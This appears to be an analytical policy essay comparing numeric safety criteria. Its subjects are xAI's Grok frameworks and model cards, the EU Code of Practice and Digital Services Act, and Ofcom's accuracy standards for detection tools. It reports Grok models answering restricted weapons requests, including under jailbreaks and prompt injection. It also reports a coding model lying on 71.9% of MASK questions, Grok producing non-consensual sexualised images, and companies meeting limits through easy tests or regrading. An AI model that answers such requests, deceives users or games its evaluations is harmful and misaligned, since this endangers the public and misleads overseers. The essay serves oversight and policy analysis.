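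## Numeric criteria in published rules: xAI, the EU and Ofcom

Meta publishes some of its error rates but not the accuracy benchmarks that its new systems must meet. In August 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, published a numeric launch criterion for requests about biological and chemical weapons, but it has not reported a result in the required form in its model cards. Regulators in the EU and the UK ask companies for criteria, error rates or evidence of accuracy, but have been more cautious about setting numbers themselves.

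### Fewer than 1 in 20

xAI's risk management framework (2025) made deployment conditional on "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". xAI measures the rate on an internal set of harmless and restricted biology and chemistry questions that it built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The framework restricts detailed help with five steps towards a weapon, including planning an attack, getting around controls on supplies and carrying out certain laboratory methods.

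The limit applies to the deployed system, so a restricted query counts against xAI only if it gets past the input filter, the model's own refusals and any filter on the answer. That amounts to a recall above 95% for all the safeguards together. Measuring the whole system is better than testing its stages separately, as OpenAI did with its biology monitor, because nobody has to guess how the stages' errors combine. However, xAI set no matching limit on false positives, so a system that refused every harmless question in the test set would still meet the criterion.

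xAI gave no reason for choosing 1 in 20. The number is close to the recall that the hypothetical service needs, but that target follows from a stated risk tolerance. xAI said it was most concerned with events that cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but did not estimate how many such events a 5% answer rate would allow.

The framework also allowed exceptions. xAI could answer restricted queries from vetted users or when the information was easy to find online, and it could release a model if the expected benefits outweighed the risks identified by a benchmark. Even so, xAI had committed to more than some competitors. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found no public safety framework for three companies.

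### What the model cards report

| Model | What xAI measured | Harmful requests answered or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | Answers to a general set of harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks | 0–1% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Input filter alone, restricted requests | 3% (biology), 0% (chemistry) |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Input filter alone, restricted requests with prompt injection | 20% (biology), 12% (chemistry) |
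| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Input filter alone, direct requests | No figure |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Refusals on internal sets of weapons questions | 0% (biology), 0% (chemistry) |

The test in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) used thousands of requests showing clear criminal intent of many kinds, so the result doesn't establish whether Grok 4 met the criterion. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that the company's earlier cards had covered only the English part of this set. On all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it didn't. If xAI had applied its limit to that set, the reasoning version would have failed.

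The filter results for Grok 4.1 come closest to testing the criterion. The system can't answer more requests than the filter lets through, so it met the 5% limit on plain requests, assuming the filter's test questions resemble those in the set built with SecureBio. With prompt injection, the filter missed 20% of biology requests, so the system would stay under 5% only if the model refused more than three-quarters of the requests that got through. xAI did not publish the model's refusal rate on those requests.

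xAI also didn't specify whether the limit covered jailbreaks, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out. According to the post, Grok 4 was still answering a direct request for instructions to make a nerve agent about a week after xAI had published its answer rates of 0% to 1%. xAI blocked the request soon afterwards. A single failure is compatible with a 1% rate, but a failure on such a blunt request suggests that the test set may have been unrealistic.

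The next two cards are also hard to compare with the criterion. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) says only that the filter refuses "almost all direct requests" for restricted knowledge. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports perfect recall on two sets of biological and chemical weapons questions, but not how many questions they contain or how many of the harmless ones the model refused. Grok 4.6 also refused 90.7% of the most severe questions in another internal biology set. These questions have no malicious intent, but answers to them could help with dangerous work. Taken at face value, the 9.3% answer rate would exceed the 1-in-20 limit, but xAI apparently ran this test without its production safeguards, so the finished product may refuse more.

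An outside test by LatchBio, a biology software company, produced a much lower refusal rate. The test mixed disguised red-team tasks with routine research tasks that could also have dangerous uses. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and that no other model in the test scored above 50% on both. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* calls the latest version of Grok 4.6 the best model the company has tested on the two measures combined, and much better than earlier versions. Grok 4.6 therefore refused 100%, 91% or 59% of biology requests, depending on who wrote them and how well they hid their purpose, though differences between versions and safeguards may also explain some of the spread.

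### A release that broke the other limit

The framework had a second numeric criterion, for dishonesty. A model had to lie on fewer than half of the 1,000 questions in MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose dishonesty rate was 71.9%, according to the AI Lab Watch post.

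xAI argued that few people would use the model as a general assistant, so the result was not a serious concern. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) also points out that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas with dangerous uses, and rates its overall risk as low. These could be good reasons for an exception, but the framework did not exempt coding models, and xAI didn't acknowledge that it was making one. An outsider could catch the breach because xAI had published both the limit and the result.

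Grok 4.1 passed narrowly, with a dishonesty rate of 49% when it reasoned first. The test had 1,000 questions, so the true rate could be slightly above 50%.

### Harms without a number

The 1-in-20 limit covered only biology and chemistry. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on the model's own refusals, because outside tests had found Grok less capable than a human professional. xAI had input filters for self-harm and child sexual abuse material, but no launch criterion for either.

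xAI (2025) repeated the limit word for word in an updated framework dated 30 December. In early 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), last updated on 22 January, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" and its content moderation as failing. None of those images counted towards the answer rate, so xAI could have met its criterion throughout.

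### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models. Under that chapter, developers decide in advance how to judge whether a risk is acceptable. For each serious risk, they define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, or use other suitable criteria, and they have to justify their choice.

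Developers then apply these criteria with a safety margin. The margin is meant to cover uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards, including the possibility that someone will get around the safeguards. Developers go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they have to act, for example by adding safeguards and assessing the model again, restricting it, or not releasing it.

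If xAI expected new jailbreaks to double the answer rate before its next test, it could build in a margin by requiring a rate below 2.5% at launch, which would keep the later rate below its 5% limit. To show this with 95% confidence, the model would have to answer none of 119 independent restricted queries, compared with 59 for the 5% limit. Grok 4.1's dishonesty rate of 49% would fail with almost any margin.

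The Code doesn't set an error rate for classifiers, though, and a developer can follow it without publishing one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a template called *Safety and Security Framework* for companies to adapt. Its sample tier for cyberattacks covers models that can carry out attacks on the scale of a nation state by themselves, at no more than roughly the cost of hiring experts. METR stresses that the Code doesn't prescribe this wording. Like the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the tier defines when a model is dangerous but not how many harmful requests its safeguards may miss.

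xAI's own framework moved in this direction. xAI (2026) dropped the 1-in-20 limit from the version that took effect on 30 June and adopted much of the Code's language. The company now promises to apply acceptance criteria with "a margin of security" and to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. That sounds stricter than the old clause on expected benefits, but xAI published no values, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The Grok 4.6 card says the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, but the public framework contains no numbers for them. The EU's AI Office receives signatories' frameworks and may know more, but the public can no longer compare a result with a limit as AI Lab Watch did.

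xAI did not explain the change. One possible incentive is a California law, in force since January 2026, under which a large developer can face penalties of up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published framework. A company that publishes "less than 1 out of 20" is much easier to penalise than one that promises an overall judgment. There is no evidence that this was xAI's reason, but a law that enforces whatever companies choose to write does reward vague writing.

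### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires those that moderate content automatically to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their systems, but it sets no accuracy target or maximum error rate. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by EU language. Meta's EU figures on automated decisions it later reversed come from a report of this kind.

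A rate based on reversals covers only wrongful removals, so a platform that correctly removed 100 posts and left 10,000 violating ones online could report an error rate of zero. The rate also depends on how easy it is to appeal. Suppose two platforms each get 10% of removals wrong and reverse every mistake that users appeal. If appealing is easier on one platform, and users there appeal half of the mistakes compared with a tenth on the other, the first will report an error rate of 5% and the second 1%.

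The duty is still useful because it lets outsiders ask, for example, why Meta reverses almost four times as large a share of automated decisions in Italian as in Romanian.

### Ofcom's accuracy standards

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can issue a Technology Notice that orders a service to use a particular technology against terrorist content or child sexual abuse. The technology must first be accredited against minimum standards of accuracy, which the government sets after taking Ofcom's advice, according to Ofcom's *Consultation*. A notice can also require a company to make its best effort to develop or find suitable technology against child abuse, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*.

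Ofcom began consulting on the standards in December 2024. One option was an audit, in which developers submit evidence of how they built and tested their technology, and the other was an audit plus independent testing. In May 2026 Ofcom backed the audit and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

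A single numeric standard would be hard to set because the tools differ so much. Suppose every tool needed at least 95% recall and at most a 0.1% false-positive rate. That false-positive limit would be too loose to be meaningful for software that matches known images, since it is more than 30,000 times the error rate Apple measured for NeuralHash. A classifier that looks for grooming in private chats might be unable to meet the same standard.

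The share of a tool's flags that are correct also depends on how common abusive content is. If a tool just met the floor, about 91% of its flags would be correct on a service where one item in a hundred is abusive, but only 9% would be where one in ten thousand is. A floor for precision would avoid that problem, but then Ofcom couldn't accredit a tool once for all services.

Testing also has practical obstacles. Images of child abuse are illegal to possess without special authority, and whether a video is terrorist propaganda or news can depend on who posted it. Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* called the evaluation of these tools "an evolving field". An audit can adapt more easily to different tools, but it relies on the developer's own evidence, which may come from data that suit its product. Without a common test, Ofcom would also find it hard to tell which of two accredited tools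 is better.

Critics of the power are mainly concerned about private messages, which notices about child abuse can cover. Civil-liberties groups and providers of encrypted services object that scanning encrypted messages would mean inspecting them on the user's device before they are encrypted. Signal, a messaging service, said in 2023 that it would leave the UK rather than weaken its encryption. That year, the government tried to reassure critics by saying that Ofcom would require scanning only if it was technically feasible and the technology had been accredited as accurate.

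High accuracy would mean fewer innocent people had their messages reported, which deals with part of the objection. It wouldn't stop the scanner from being used to search for other things, which was also a worry with Apple's photo scanning. But the accuracy standards also protect users, because without them Ofcom could order a company to use a tool that nobody had shown to work.

As of February 2026, Ofcom had issued no notices under this power because the government had not yet approved any standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices*. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (CSEA is child sexual exploitation and abuse) on 4 September 2026. A tool must still be accredited before Ofcom can order a service to use it. If the government followed Ofcom's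 advice on audits, the quality of each accreditation will depend mostly on how rigorously the auditors question the developer's own tests.

### Meeting a number with an easy test

The main weakness of a published limit is that the company usually controls the test. Suppose a system answers 1% of blunt requests for restricted information and 30% of well-disguised ones. If a tenth of the test queries are disguised, its answer rate is 3.9% and it meets xAI's old limit. If a fifth are disguised, the rate is 6.8% and it fails. The company could then pass by adding blunt queries, perhaps simply because it believes a larger test is better.

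A company can also change how it grades the answers. The Grok 4.20 card used a modified version of MASK and reported a dishonesty rate of 27%. For Grok 4.6, xAI stopped counting answers as lies when the model was obviously playing a role, and the rate was 1.9%. The correction is defensible, since readers of the AI Lab Watch post had criticised the original benchmark for much the same flaw. But a 50% limit set for the old grading means little under the new one, so a company that changes the grading should set the limit again before it sees the results.

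An independent tester can reduce both problems by choosing the mix of queries and keeping them secret. The company then can't train on the test or fill it with easy cases, although the public has to trust the tester's choices instead of the company's. SecureBio's help in building xAI's set made the test partly independent, but xAI still decided which results to publish. A stronger version of the 1-in-20 rule would have an outside body run the test and publish the share of disguised queries, the number of answers, and how many harmless questions the system refused.
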